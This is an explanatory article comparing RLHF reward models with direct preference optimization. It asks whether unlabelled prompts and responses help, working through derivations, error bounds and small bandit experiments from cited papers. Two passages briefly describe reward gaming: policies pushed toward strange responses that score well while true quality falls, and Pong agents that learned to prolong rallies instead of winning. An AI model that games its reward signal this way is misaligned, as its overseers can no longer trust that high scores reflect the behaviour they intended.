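# Unlabelled data in preference training: learned reward models compared with DPO

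## Reward models, DPO and the kinds of unlabelled data

Preference training is a late stage of language model development in which developers steer the model toward responses that people prefer. By then the model has learned to continue text by training on a very large amount of it, and has usually also learned to answer questions in a conversational format. Tone, tact and the right amount of detail are hard to write down as rules, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer, so developers collect these comparisons and train on them.

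Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. Developers first use preference comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that DPO and similar methods perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several head-to-head reports, but that developers of leading models still use them extensively because they are simple.

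A reward model can score responses that no person has compared, so RLHF, unlike DPO in its basic form, can train on prompts and responses that carry no human judgement. Researchers disagree about how much of an advantage this gives RLHF, even though human judgements are expensive and prompts are nearly free. Some hold that unlabelled data remove errors that DPO leaves in place. Others attribute RLHF's advantage to the reward model itself and think the extra data add little. A third group thinks that a DPO-trained model can label the data itself.

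### Preference data and the Bradley–Terry model

Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two responses and a judgement of which response is better. In TL;DR, a dataset used in many of the experiments, the prompts are Reddit posts, the responses are short summaries, and people chose the better summary. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes other datasets in which a language model made the judgement or votes on a web forum were used instead. The 14 datasets it compares range from about 7,000 to 500,000 records.

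Learning from such records takes an assumption about how judgements arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden reward r(x, y), and makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

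Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When the two rewards are equal, the judge picks each response half the time. When the better response's reward is higher by 1, the judge picks it 73% of the time, and when it is higher by 2, 88% of the time.

The model puts all judges on one scale and treats disagreement among them as noise. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption unreasonable when the judgements come from many raters, as they must in any large dataset, but uses it for most of its analysis. Standard RLHF and DPO both make the assumption, so its faults are no reason to prefer either method.

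### Reward models

A reward model is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer changed. The original layer outputs probabilities for the next word, and the new one outputs a single number, the score. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. That amounts to minimising, averaged over the records,

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

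where y_w is the response that won the comparison and y_l the one that lost. If the network scores both alike, the loss is 0.69. A gap of 2 in the right direction brings it down to 0.13, and a gap of 2 in the wrong direction raises it to 2.13.

A reward model is trained on pairs of responses, but once trained it can give a numerical score to any single response to any prompt, even if nobody has compared that response with another. Every use of unlabelled data in RLHF depends on this.

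Comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the gaps between those scores unchanged, so the loss stays the same. If a summary of one post scores 3 and a summary of another post scores 1, the comparisons alone give no reason to think the first summary is better.

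The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which involves no further training. The language model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Ivison and colleagues used an N of 16 to test reward models this way. Rafailov and colleagues went up to 128 for dialogue, where the gains levelled off, and they judged the method impractical because every query requires generating N responses.

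Rejection sampling is closely related, but it fine-tunes the language model on the winning responses, so the extra computation happens during training instead. Lambert describes two ways to pick the winners. One takes the best response to each prompt, which only requires comparing scores within a prompt. The other takes the highest scores in the whole pool, which compares scores across prompts, so the undetermined constant in each prompt's scores can change which responses it keeps. In a worked example with five prompts and four responses to each, the pool-wide rule keeps two responses to one prompt and none to another, a choice that pairwise comparisons alone cannot justify.

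### The KL-regularised objective and PPO

Full RLHF trains the language model against the scores. In this setting researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that turns prompts into responses. Training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r(x, y)] is the average score over prompts x from some collection and responses y that the policy π generates. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from which training started. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's own responses, and it equals zero only when the two policies agree. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

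The penalty is used because a reward model is accurate only on responses somewhat like those in its training data. Without the penalty, training could push the policy toward strange responses that happen to score well, so that the score rises while true quality falls, a failure called over-optimization. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective takes a prompt, a response from the policy and a score. It includes no human judgement, so any prompt can be used.

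Because text consists of discrete words, a score can't be differentiated through the generated text back to the policy. The standard tool is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. In outline, PPO takes a batch of prompts, generates a response to each with the current policy, scores the responses with the reward model and subtracts β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] from each score. For example, if a summary scores 1.5 and the policy has become 20 times as likely to generate it as the reference policy, then with β at 0.1 the adjusted score is 1.5 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.2.

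PPO then makes the responses that scored better than expected more probable and the others less probable, while limiting how far a single update can move the policy. Another network, the value model, predicts the expected score. The updated policy then generates new responses, and the cycle repeats. Responses sampled from the policy being trained are called on-policy responses. A drawback of PPO, according to Ivison and colleagues, is that it requires training both a reward model and a value model and generating text throughout training, which is slow.

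### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. Take one prompt x and any reward function r. Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into a minimisation, in which the policy should make the average of

log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β

as small as possible. The reward can move inside the logarithm, which then contains π(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). That denominator is nearly a probability distribution over responses, and fails to be one only because it does not sum to 1. Dividing it by its own sum over all possible responses,

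Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

repairs this, at the price of a leftover term, −log Z(x), which does not depend on the policy. What remains is the KL divergence between π and the repaired distribution. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy for the reward r is

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1. It is exact but hard to use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could generate.

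Rafailov and colleagues got round Z(x) by turning the formula inside out. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

so the reward of a response equals a log-probability ratio plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between the rewards of two responses to one prompt. In that gap β log Z(x) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it drops out. Putting the rest into the reward-model loss, with the trainable policy π in place of π_r, yields the DPO loss:

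L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], the policy's implicit reward. Minimising it requires only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to texts already in the dataset, so DPO needs no sampling or reinforcement learning.

Suppose a post has only two possible summaries, A and B. The reference policy generates A 20% of the time and B 80%, and people prefer A in four comparisons out of five. Under Bradley–Terry, A's reward is then higher than B's by log 4, or 1.39. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies A's probability by 4 relative to B's, which gives weights of 0.8 each, or 50% each after rescaling. The implicit rewards are log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 for A and log(0.5/0.8) = −0.47 for B, so the gap between them is again 1.39. Adding 10 to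 both true rewards would not change the reward gap, the policy's probabilities or the implicit rewards.

Pairwise data cannot determine the reward's constant for each prompt, so DPO can use the constant that makes Z(x) disappear. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this choice loses no generality. If the reference policy gives every response some probability, then for every reward function there is exactly one that differs from it only by a constant for each prompt and has the form of a log-probability ratio. In principle, DPO can therefore express any preferences a reward model can, but the two may not learn the same thing from a limited number of pairs.

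Each DPO update raises the probability of y_w relative to that of y_l, more strongly when the implicit reward ranks the pair in the wrong order. Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall, with that of y_l falling further. The probabilities of all other responses to the prompt, including those the policy is now most likely to generate, change only as a side effect.

### A labelled pair and an unlabelled prompt

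A Reddit post about a quarrel with a flatmate might come with two summaries and a record that an annotator preferred the shorter one. Another post, about a lost dog, might have no summaries and no recorded preference.

In the RLHF pipeline, the flatmate pair contributes one term to the reward-model loss. When PPO begins, both the flatmate post and the lost-dog post can serve as prompts. For each post, the policy generates a summary, the reward model scores it, and the policy is updated. Li, Xu and Yu (2023) point out in *Policy Optimization in RLHF* that the two original summaries of the flatmate post are no longer used, because the policy now generates its own. The lost-dog post is therefore used in training, though the reward model's scores for its summaries may be wrong.

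The flatmate pair contributes one term to the DPO loss. The lost-dog post contributes none, because the loss requires a preferred summary y_w and a rejected summary y_l, and the post has neither. Generating two summaries with the policy would give two implicit rewards but no label to determine which one to raise. One could enter the pair in both orders with half weight each, but this loss is smallest when the two implicit rewards are equal, so it would only pull the odds between the summaries back to their value under the reference policy.

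DPO cannot simply add the extra prompts to its formula, either. Li and colleagues attribute this to DPO's derivation, which combines reward learning and policy learning into a single loss. The two can be combined only if they use the same training distribution, so they become separate stages again when the policy trains on prompts or responses that are not in the comparisons.

### Kinds of unlabelled data

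"Unlabelled data" covers several kinds of data, and experiments often vary more than one at a time. Li and colleagues assign separate errors to responses and prompts in their error analysis, and write down a different objective for each.

New responses to prompts already in the preference dataset require only computation. The policy generates them during training, and the reward model scores them. PPO uses at least this much unlabelled data beyond what DPO uses. When Ivison and colleagues compared the two algorithms on "exactly the same data", they meant the same labelled data and the same prompts, and they note that PPO also trained on its own generations.

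New prompts have to be obtained, but nobody has to judge the responses to them. Li and colleagues cite LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has a million prompts from real users and no preference annotations, and remark that such sets are usually at least as large as the labelled one. Developers can also choose new prompts to suit a purpose, such as mathematics problems to improve a model's mathematics. Adding new prompts always adds new responses too, because the policy has to generate them. To measure the effect of the prompts alone, an experimenter must therefore compare against a run that already samples new responses to the old prompts. A comparison with plain DPO would combine the effect of new prompts with that of new responses.

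The remaining kind of unlabelled data is existing prompt-response pairs without comparisons, such as chat logs, forum answers and demonstrations that people wrote for an earlier training stage. These responses are fixed and did not come from the policy. If a prompt has two responses, a reward model can score both to make a labelled pair. If it has only one, the score alone is not very informative, because scores are only defined up to an added constant for each prompt, so a second response is needed for comparison. SPIN samples this second response from the policy and assumes that the demonstration is always better. Swamy and colleagues prove that a linear variant of SPIN makes, on average, exactly the same update as plain imitation of the demonstrations, so the sampled responses in that variant add no new information about what people prefer.

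### Online DPO and self-labelling

Unlabelled data can also be used without PPO. Online DPO applies the DPO loss to fresh responses from the policy, after a labeller has sorted them into winners and losers.

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of online DPO in which each step draws a prompt, samples two responses from the current policy, asks a large language model which is better, and makes one DPO update with the answer. To cancel any bias toward the first response, the method queries the annotator with the responses in both orders and averages the results. It uses no reward model, value model or PPO. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) describes online DPO similarly, with candidates from the current policy, an annotator model that labels them and a fixed reference policy.

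A reward model can also do the labelling. Swamy and colleagues sampled 25 responses to each prompt in the preference dataset, ranked them with a reward model, and used the highest- and lowest-ranked responses as a preference pair for DPO. They used the same optimiser and settings as in their ordinary DPO runs, so only the training data differed. Repeating this kind of process in rounds is called iterative DPO. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), each round starts with 16 responses per prompt, scored by an off-the-shelf reward model, and the model trained in that round generates the responses for the next.

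If a labeller is available, the lost-dog post is as useful to DPO as to PPO. The policy generates two summaries and the labeller picks one, which becomes y_w in the DPO loss, while the other becomes y_l. Whether unlabelled data can be used this way depends on having a labeller. The choice between PPO and DPO is a separate one that determines how labels are turned into updates.

The source of the labeller's judgement also matters. Swamy and colleagues trained their labeller on the same comparisons that DPO used, so it had no additional human judgements. Guo and colleagues used the large version of Google's PaLM 2 to judge the output of the extra-small version. A labeller so much more capable than the policy can add knowledge that the original comparisons lacked. If online DPO beats ordinary DPO in such a setup, the gain may come from the fresh responses, the better judge or both.

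Rafailov and colleagues trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO on TL;DR. The PPO policy also trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts. They then tested both policies on CNN and Daily Mail news articles, which neither had trained on, and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries against reference summaries. DPO won 36% of its comparisons and PPO 26% when each policy always chose its most probable next word, and 31% and 23% when the choice was slightly random. The extra posts were evidently not enough to put PPO ahead. It is impossible to tell how much they helped, because there was no PPO run without them and a weak PPO run could have hidden a real benefit. Rafailov and colleagues present the result only as initial evidence.

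Its closing discussion raises the question of whether DPO could also use such prompts as effectively, through self-labelling. A DPO-trained policy has an implicit reward for any response it can generate, so it could sample two summaries of an unlabelled post, rank them by implicit reward and train on the pair. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* later used this idea for further rounds of DPO. The 2023 paper left open whether labels from the policy being trained could match those from a separate reward model.

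## The view that unlabelled data remove errors DPO leaves in place

If a reward model can learn what people want from a modest number of comparisons, developers can use it to score far more behaviour than people could judge. On this view, DPO leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused.

### Early uses of reward models on unjudged behaviour

The idea is older than preference training for chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to move simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the true reward. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A reward model trained on these choices then scored everything the agent did, and a reinforcement learning algorithm used the scores to train the agent.

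On the Atari games, people compared 5,500 pairs of 25-timestep clips while the agent played for 50 million timesteps. People therefore saw at most 275,000 timesteps, or 0.55% of the total, and the agent's feedback on the rest came from the reward model alone. On the simulated robots, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. On Atari, the agent trained on human feedback did as well as ordinary reinforcement learning in some games, but in Qbert it never got past the first level.

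Christiano and colleagues estimate that learning a reward model cut human effort about a thousandfold. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing for the same run cost about $25. Reducing the number of comparisons further would have saved little.

These savings depended on people continuing to compare new clips as the agent improved. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start, the agent's behaviour drifted away from anything the reward model had trained on, and the results were poor. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

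OpenAI applied the method to a general-purpose language model, GPT-3, to produce InstructGPT, which follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate prompt set for each stage. The reward model learned from rankings of four to nine responses to each of 33,207 prompts. PPO used 31,144 customer prompts, none with human labels. It ran for 256,000 episodes of one response each, or about eight per prompt, and the reward model scored every response.

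Those scores were roughly as reliable as another labeller's opinion. In cross-validation, reward models correctly predicted 72% of the preferences of labellers they had learned from and 70% of those of other labellers, while two labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. But the baselines Ouyang and colleagues used had no preference training, so the result is evidence for the whole pipeline and doesn't isolate how much the unlabelled prompts contributed.

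### Three sources of error

Li and colleagues offer an account of why such prompts should help. They treat preference training as a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which a learner observes a situation s, takes one action a and receives a reward r(s, a). For a language model, s is the prompt and a is the response. The aim is a policy π with a high expected reward,

J(π) = E_s E_a [r(s, a)]

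where the outer average runs over all the prompts that users might send and the inner one over all the responses that π might give. Nobody can compute J, so every training method works with an approximation, and Li and colleagues trace its error to three sources.

- **Reward error.** The true reward r is unknown. Training has to use an estimate r̂, which is imperfect mainly because comparisons are expensive and therefore few.
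- **Response error.** The average over responses covers everything the policy might write, but training may use only a few responses to each prompt.
- **Prompt error.** The average over prompts covers everything users might ask, but training uses a finite collection.

In this account, DPO has all three errors, because it uses only the labelled prompts and two responses to each. Training a policy on a reward model's scores reduces the response error even with only the labelled prompts, because the policy can generate as many responses as the available compute allows. Adding new prompts also reduces the prompt error. The reward error is the same for all the methods, because they learn from the same comparisons.

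Li and colleagues see a precedent in imitation learning, where a policy learns from an expert's demonstrations. Behavioural cloning raises the probability of the expert's actions in the demonstrated situations, much as DPO raises the probability of preferred responses. Adversarial imitation infers a reward from the demonstrations and also trains the policy in other situations. Li and colleagues cite a proof that it can do better than behavioural cloning. The parallel is closer for responses than for prompts. A cloned policy's mistakes can lead it into unfamiliar situations, just as a language model can write an odd opening sentence that leads it into a kind of text it never trained on. Unfamiliar prompts don't arise this way, because the model's responses don't affect which prompts users send.

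### Proposition 1 and its proof

Proposition 1 states this account as a bound on the optimality gap, which is the difference in expected reward between the best policy π* and the learned policy π̂. With β set to 0, which removes the KL penalty, the gap is at most a sum of terms for the three errors.

The proof compares J with the approximation that training actually maximises. Call that approximation Ĵ. It uses r̂ in place of r and finite samples in place of the two averages. Adding and subtracting Ĵ splits the gap into three parts:

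J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ maximizes Ĵ. Each of the other two is at most the largest difference between J and Ĵ over all policies. The bound has to cover every policy at once because training selects π̂ for its high score on this particular sample, and that score may be high partly by chance.

It remains to bound the difference between J and Ĵ, which takes one replacement at a time. Replacing r by r̂ changes the expected reward by no more than ε_reward, the largest error that r̂ makes on any prompt and response. Replacing the average over all prompts by an average over a sample adds at most ε_prompt, and doing the same for responses adds at most ε_response. Both outer brackets pick up all three errors, so

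J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2(ε_reward + ε_response + ε_prompt)

Suppose r̂ is never wrong by more than 0.1 and the two sampling errors are 0.2 each. The bound is then 1.0. Averaging over all responses removes one sampling error and lowers the bound to 0.6. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a hundred times as many prompts would cut the prompt error to 0.02 and the bound to 0.24. Unlabelled data could not bring the bound below 0.2, the part that comes from the reward model's error.

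### A bandit with four actions

Li and colleagues tested the account on problems small enough for them to know the true reward. In the simplest, a prompt is a number s between 0 and 1, there are four possible actions, numbered 0 to 3, and the reward is

r(s, a) = (a + 1) cos(πs) + 2 sin(πs)/(a + 1)

(Here π is the number 3.14.) When s is small, the cosine term dominates and gives higher actions larger rewards. At s = 0.1 the rewards for actions 0 to 3 are 1.57, 2.21, 3.06 and 3.96, so action 3 is best. At s = 0.6 they are 1.59, 0.33, −0.29 and −0.76, so action 0 is best. The best action switches from 3 to 0 where tan(πs) = 2, near s = 0.35. Actions 1 and 2 are never best. The best policy earns an average reward of 1.86, which is 1.20 more than choosing at random.

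The reward model has the same form but has to learn the two coefficients, whose true values are 1 and 2:

r̂(s, a) = θ₁(a + 1) cos(πs) + θ₂ sin(πs)/(a + 1)

It learned them from 20 noisy comparisons between randomly chosen actions. The fitted model's rankings matched the labels on only 60% to 80% of those pairs, partly because under Bradley–Terry the worse action sometimes wins.

Twenty noisy comparisons can still give useful estimates when there are only two numbers to estimate. With those estimates, the formula scores every action at every s, including values of s that appear in no comparison. Suppose the estimates are 1.3 and 1.6. The action with the highest fitted reward then changes from action 3 to action 0 near s = 0.40 instead of 0.35. That action is wrong only between those two points, where the two actions have similar rewards, and always choosing it would lower the average reward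 by just 0.014.

The policy has two parameters of its own, and its probability for each action is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of two features. Li and colleagues ran one version of the experiment with the same features as the reward model's and another with the sine and cosine swapped, which made the policy's features poorly suited to the task. They trained one policy with DPO on the 20 labelled pairs, a second on the reward model's scores at the 20 labelled prompts, and a third on its scores at 200 new prompts.

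They then repeated the comparison with neural networks. A prompt was now a list of 50 numbers, there were ten actions, and a fixed random network supplied the true reward. The reward model and the policy were both networks with two hidden layers, and each had to learn its own features from 50 comparisons. The table gives the optimality gaps averaged over ten runs; lower is better.

| Task | DPO | Reward model, labelled prompts | Reward model, new prompts |
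|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, shared features | 0.0865 | 0.0688 | 0.0652 |
| Linear, mismatched features | 0.4871 | 0.2828 | 0.2685 |
| Neural networks | 0.4353 | 0.323 | 0.1967 to 0.1855 |

In all three tasks, the order matches the error account's prediction. In the linear tasks, however, most of the improvement comes from the step that adds no new prompts. Going from 20 old prompts to 200 new ones should cut ordinary sampling error by about two-thirds, but it lowered the gap by only 5% in both versions. Prompt error must therefore have been a small part of the initial gap.

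New prompts made a large difference only for the neural networks. With 100 new prompts, twice the number of labelled ones, the gap fell from 0.323 to 0.1967. Larger sets reduced it only to 0.1855, so 100 prompts were enough for more than 90% of the available gain.

### Why the linear results need another explanation

Li and colleagues stress that unlabelled data help significantly even when the policy has good features. Their evidence comes from the version with shared features, where sampling error cannot explain the gap.

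The reference policy in these experiments chooses uniformly, so it drops out of the DPO loss. Two implicit rewards then differ by β times the policy's parameters times the difference in features, and two reward-model scores differ by the reward model's parameters times the same difference in features. Both methods therefore fit the same formula to the same 20 comparisons. If both reach their optimum, the DPO policy's parameters equal the reward model's divided by β.

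Reinforcement learning should find these same parameters. At any prompt, the best policy for r̂ gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r̂(s, a)/β), and a policy with shared features can do this at every s at once. Reinforcement learning on the 20 old prompts therefore leads to the same solution as on the 200 new ones, and DPO has already reached it without reinforcement learning on either set. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that in linear models of this kind, the reward model and the policy have the same optimal parameters and need the same number of comparisons.

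The differences between 0.0865, 0.0688 and 0.0652 probably come from training that stopped before reaching the optimum, a source of error that the three-part account leaves out. With β at 0.01, the true coefficients 1 and 2 correspond to policy parameters of 100 and 200. Li and colleagues trained the policies using AdaGrad with a step size of 0.1, and AdaGrad's steps shrink as training goes on. If the gradients stayed about the same size, a parameter would need about 250,000 steps to get from 0 to 100. Shorter runs would leave the policies' probabilities less extreme than they should be, by an amount that could easily differ between methods.

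Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) reach a similar result in a more general setting. Their paper, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, proves upper and lower bounds for linear rewards and policies of this type. Apart from a term for the KL penalty, RLHF's gap scales as √(d_R/n), where d_R is the number of reward parameters and n is the number of comparisons. DPO's gap scales as d_P/(βn), where d_P is the number of policy parameters. If β is proportional to √(d_P/n), DPO's rate becomes √(d_P/n), which equals RLHF's when the reward and the policy have the same number of parameters, as they do in the four-action bandit. Neither rate depends on the number of unlabelled prompts.

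The mismatched version favours the reward model more, but again not mainly because of sampling. With the sine and cosine swapped, no setting of the policy's two parameters reproduces the best policy. As s grows, the policy's most likely action either moves from 3 to 0 through the two middle actions, which are never best, or switches directly but too late, at s = 0.5. Among policies that always take their most likely action, the smallest gap is about 0.08.

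Reinforcement learning on an accurate reward searches for that compromise, because it maximises expected reward within the policy's limits. DPO instead fits its parameters to the comparisons, including those between two bad actions that a good policy would never take. A rough calculation using least squares instead of the logistic loss gives DPO a gap of about 0.15 on this task, even with unlimited comparisons.

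Shi and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the best policy, then with infinite data RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and in some cases strictly better. They also construct a case in which online DPO, with fresh responses and labels that follow the true preferences, does no better than ordinary DPO. RLHF's advantage here depends on unlabelled responses, since a reward model can only train a policy by scoring responses the policy generates. But the error DPO leaves in place persists even with infinite data, so collecting more responses or prompts for DPO would not remove it.

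### What the neural networks add

In the neural task, the policy was flexible enough for the choice of prompts to matter. A network trained on 50 points in a 50-dimensional space can fit them in many different ways, so its behaviour at other points is largely due to chance. Scores at new prompts constrain that behaviour. This task gives the strongest result for the view that unlabelled prompts remove a separate error.

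The size of the gain is a little surprising. Going from 50 prompts to 100 would normally reduce a sampling error by 29%, but the gap fell by 39%, even though part of it must have been reward error that adding prompts could not remove. One possible reason is that the reward network had trained on noisy labels at the 50 old prompts and may have memorised some of the mistakes, which a policy trained on those same prompts would copy. The new prompts had no labels for the network to memorise.

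The DPO policy and the reward network learned from the same 50 comparisons, and the DPO policy has an implicit reward for every action at every new prompt. Training on the reward network's scores could therefore improve on DPO only if those scores ranked the actions better than the implicit reward did. They evidently did in this task, but the decomposition doesn't explain why, because it treats reward error as common to all the methods. Language models, unlike these networks, begin preference training with features learned from a huge amount of text, so experiments on language models are needed to find out whether new prompts help them as much.

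### Assumptions behind the bound

Even where sampling error is real, Proposition 1 is weaker support for unlabelled data than it appears, because it compares upper limits on the gap, and a method with a higher limit need not have a larger gap. In the four-action bandit with shared features, for example, the account gives DPO two extra error terms, yet DPO and RLHF have the same optimum.

DPO also fits the proof poorly. The DPO loss multiplies the implicit rewards by β, so when β is 0 every policy has the same loss, 0.69, and the method learns nothing. At larger values of β, DPO uses the two responses to a prompt to estimate a difference in reward, not an average as the notion of response error suggests. The policy's parameters then generalize that estimate to other responses and prompts. How much DPO loses by training on only two responses depends on how well they generalize it.

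For the reward-model methods, Li and colleagues assume that training can average over all responses exactly. This is easy with four or ten actions, but a language model has far too many possible responses, so PPO has to sample them, which reduces response error without eliminating it. InstructGPT's eight or so responses to each prompt did not come from a single policy, because the policy changed from one response to the next. The bandit experiments compare averaging over two actions with averaging over all of them, so they can't show how much a realistic number of samples would reduce the error.

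The most consequential assumption concerns the reward model's error, which the proof represents by a single figure, the largest error on any prompt and response. New data cannot raise this maximum because it already includes them, so within the bound more unlabelled data can never do harm. The experiments don't test this assumption, because Li and colleagues drew the new prompts from the same uniform distribution as the labelled ones. In practice a reward model may be less accurate on unfamiliar prompts, as happened with unfamiliar play in Christiano's Pong experiments, and extra prompts then reduce the prompt error but increase the reward error. If the reward error were 0.1 on the labelled prompts and 0.25 on the new ones, and the new prompts cut the prompt error from 0.2 to 0.05, the total would be 0.3 with or without the new prompts, so adding them would bring no benefit.

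## The view that the reward model helps and the unlabelled data do not

A reward model's score for a summary that nobody has judged is a prediction based on the labelled comparisons, which DPO also trains on. Swamy and colleagues therefore doubt that unlabelled data explain RLHF's advantage. They argue that RLHF does better because a reward is easier to learn than a policy, and that the unlabelled responses only serve to train the policy on that reward.

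### No new information about preferences

Their argument starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If someone computes Z from Y with no other access to X, then Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does. Here X is what people prefer, Y is the set of labelled comparisons, and Z is the set of labels that a reward model trained on those comparisons gives to new responses.

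A judgement between two responses carries at most one bit of information. The TL;DR training set has about 92,900 comparisons, so its judgements hold at most that many bits about people's preferences. If the reward model then labelled ten million new pairs, those labels together would still hold no more than that.

This reasoning assumes that the reward model has no other source of knowledge about preferences. But a pretrained network has already learned a good deal about what people like from its training text. Swamy and colleagues started the reward model and the policy from the same fine-tuned network, so neither had an advantage. A reward model built on a larger network, or trained on other comparisons, could add new information, as could a large judge like the PaLM 2 model that Guo and colleagues used.

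Sampling responses from the policy adds no information about preferences either. Given a reward model, one could in principle compute the best policy without sampling, by scoring every complete response and working backwards one word at a time. This is impractical for language, so the policy has to learn from samples.

The inequality limits how much information the labels contain, but a learner may not extract all of it, and redundant examples can make a solution easier to find. Swamy and colleagues compare this to filling in more squares of a Sudoku grid that already has a unique solution. The extra squares follow from the ones already given, but they make the puzzle quicker to solve. Unlabelled data might help a policy in the same way, though when they nearly tripled the training data with extra prompts, their policy hardly improved.

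### When RLHF and DPO reach the same policy

If the extra data add no information, one might expect RLHF and DPO to produce the same policy. Swamy and colleagues prove that they do under certain conditions. The simpler of their two theorems leaves out the reference policy and replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses. It assumes that both methods optimise exactly and that the reward model can represent the same reward functions as the policy. A policy represents a reward function through log π(y|x), the log-probability it gives to a whole response.

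In the proof, RLHF first fits the reward function r̂ that makes the recorded judgements most probable. Direct training fits the policy π̂ whose log-probabilities make those judgements most probable. Both minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same function, and r̂(x, y) = log π̂(y|x).

Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward plus entropy. By the same algebra as in the derivation of DPO, that policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp r̂(x, y). But exp r̂(x, y) is just π̂(y|x), which already sums to 1 over all responses, so

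π_RLHF(y|x) = exp r̂(x, y) / Σ_y′ exp r̂(x, y′) = π̂(y|x)

The reward model was an unnecessary step, because reinforcement learning produces the same policy as direct training. Swamy and colleagues show that if several solutions fit the judgements equally well, the two methods have the same set of solutions.

A second theorem restores the reference policy and covers DPO itself. It also assumes that the network can represent the policies one would get by fitting the comparisons with no limits on the policy, both with and without the reference policy in the loss. Neither theorem requires many comparisons, or comparisons that cover every kind of response. The four-action bandit with shared features, where DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, behaves the same way.

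New prompts add little under these conditions. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on only a few prompts might not match the reward model on others, and training on more prompts would correct that. But at best the policy would then match the reward model on every prompt, as DPO's policy already does.

In practice, online DPO beat ordinary DPO on TL;DR even though the reward model and the policy had nearly the same architecture, the same starting point and the same comparisons, so at least one assumption must fail. Swamy and colleagues think imperfect optimisation is unlikely to be the cause, because it affects both versions equally. It is hard to be sure of this, because the two versions train on different responses and incomplete training probably did produce gaps in the shared-feature bandit.

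### What unlabelled prompts can reveal

Prompts do contain information about which prompts users will send, though not about which responses they prefer. This information matters when a policy cannot do well on everything. If a small model can improve its recipes only by making its code worse, and vice versa, it is useful to have a log showing that nine in ten requests are for recipes, even if nobody has judged any responses. The best compromise in the four-action bandit with mismatched features also depends on how often each value of s occurs.

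Researchers in semi-supervised learning, which uses labelled and unlabelled examples together, have long asked whether knowing the inputs reduces the number of labels a learner needs. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) considered a learner that knows exactly how often each input occurs, which is more than any finite set of unlabelled examples could provide. They proved that for some simple classification problems on a line, with smooth input distributions, this knowledge reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as 2.

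A cut-off on a line shows where a factor of 2 can come from. Suppose every input below some unknown point has the label "no" and every input above it "yes". The closest labelled examples are a "no" at 0.4 and a "yes" at 0.6, so the cut-off lies between them. A learner that places it at 0.4 might misclassify every input in the gap. A learner that knows the input distribution can place it so that half of the gap's inputs fall on each side, and then misclassifies at most half of them. Only another label can narrow the gap, however precisely the learner knows the distribution.

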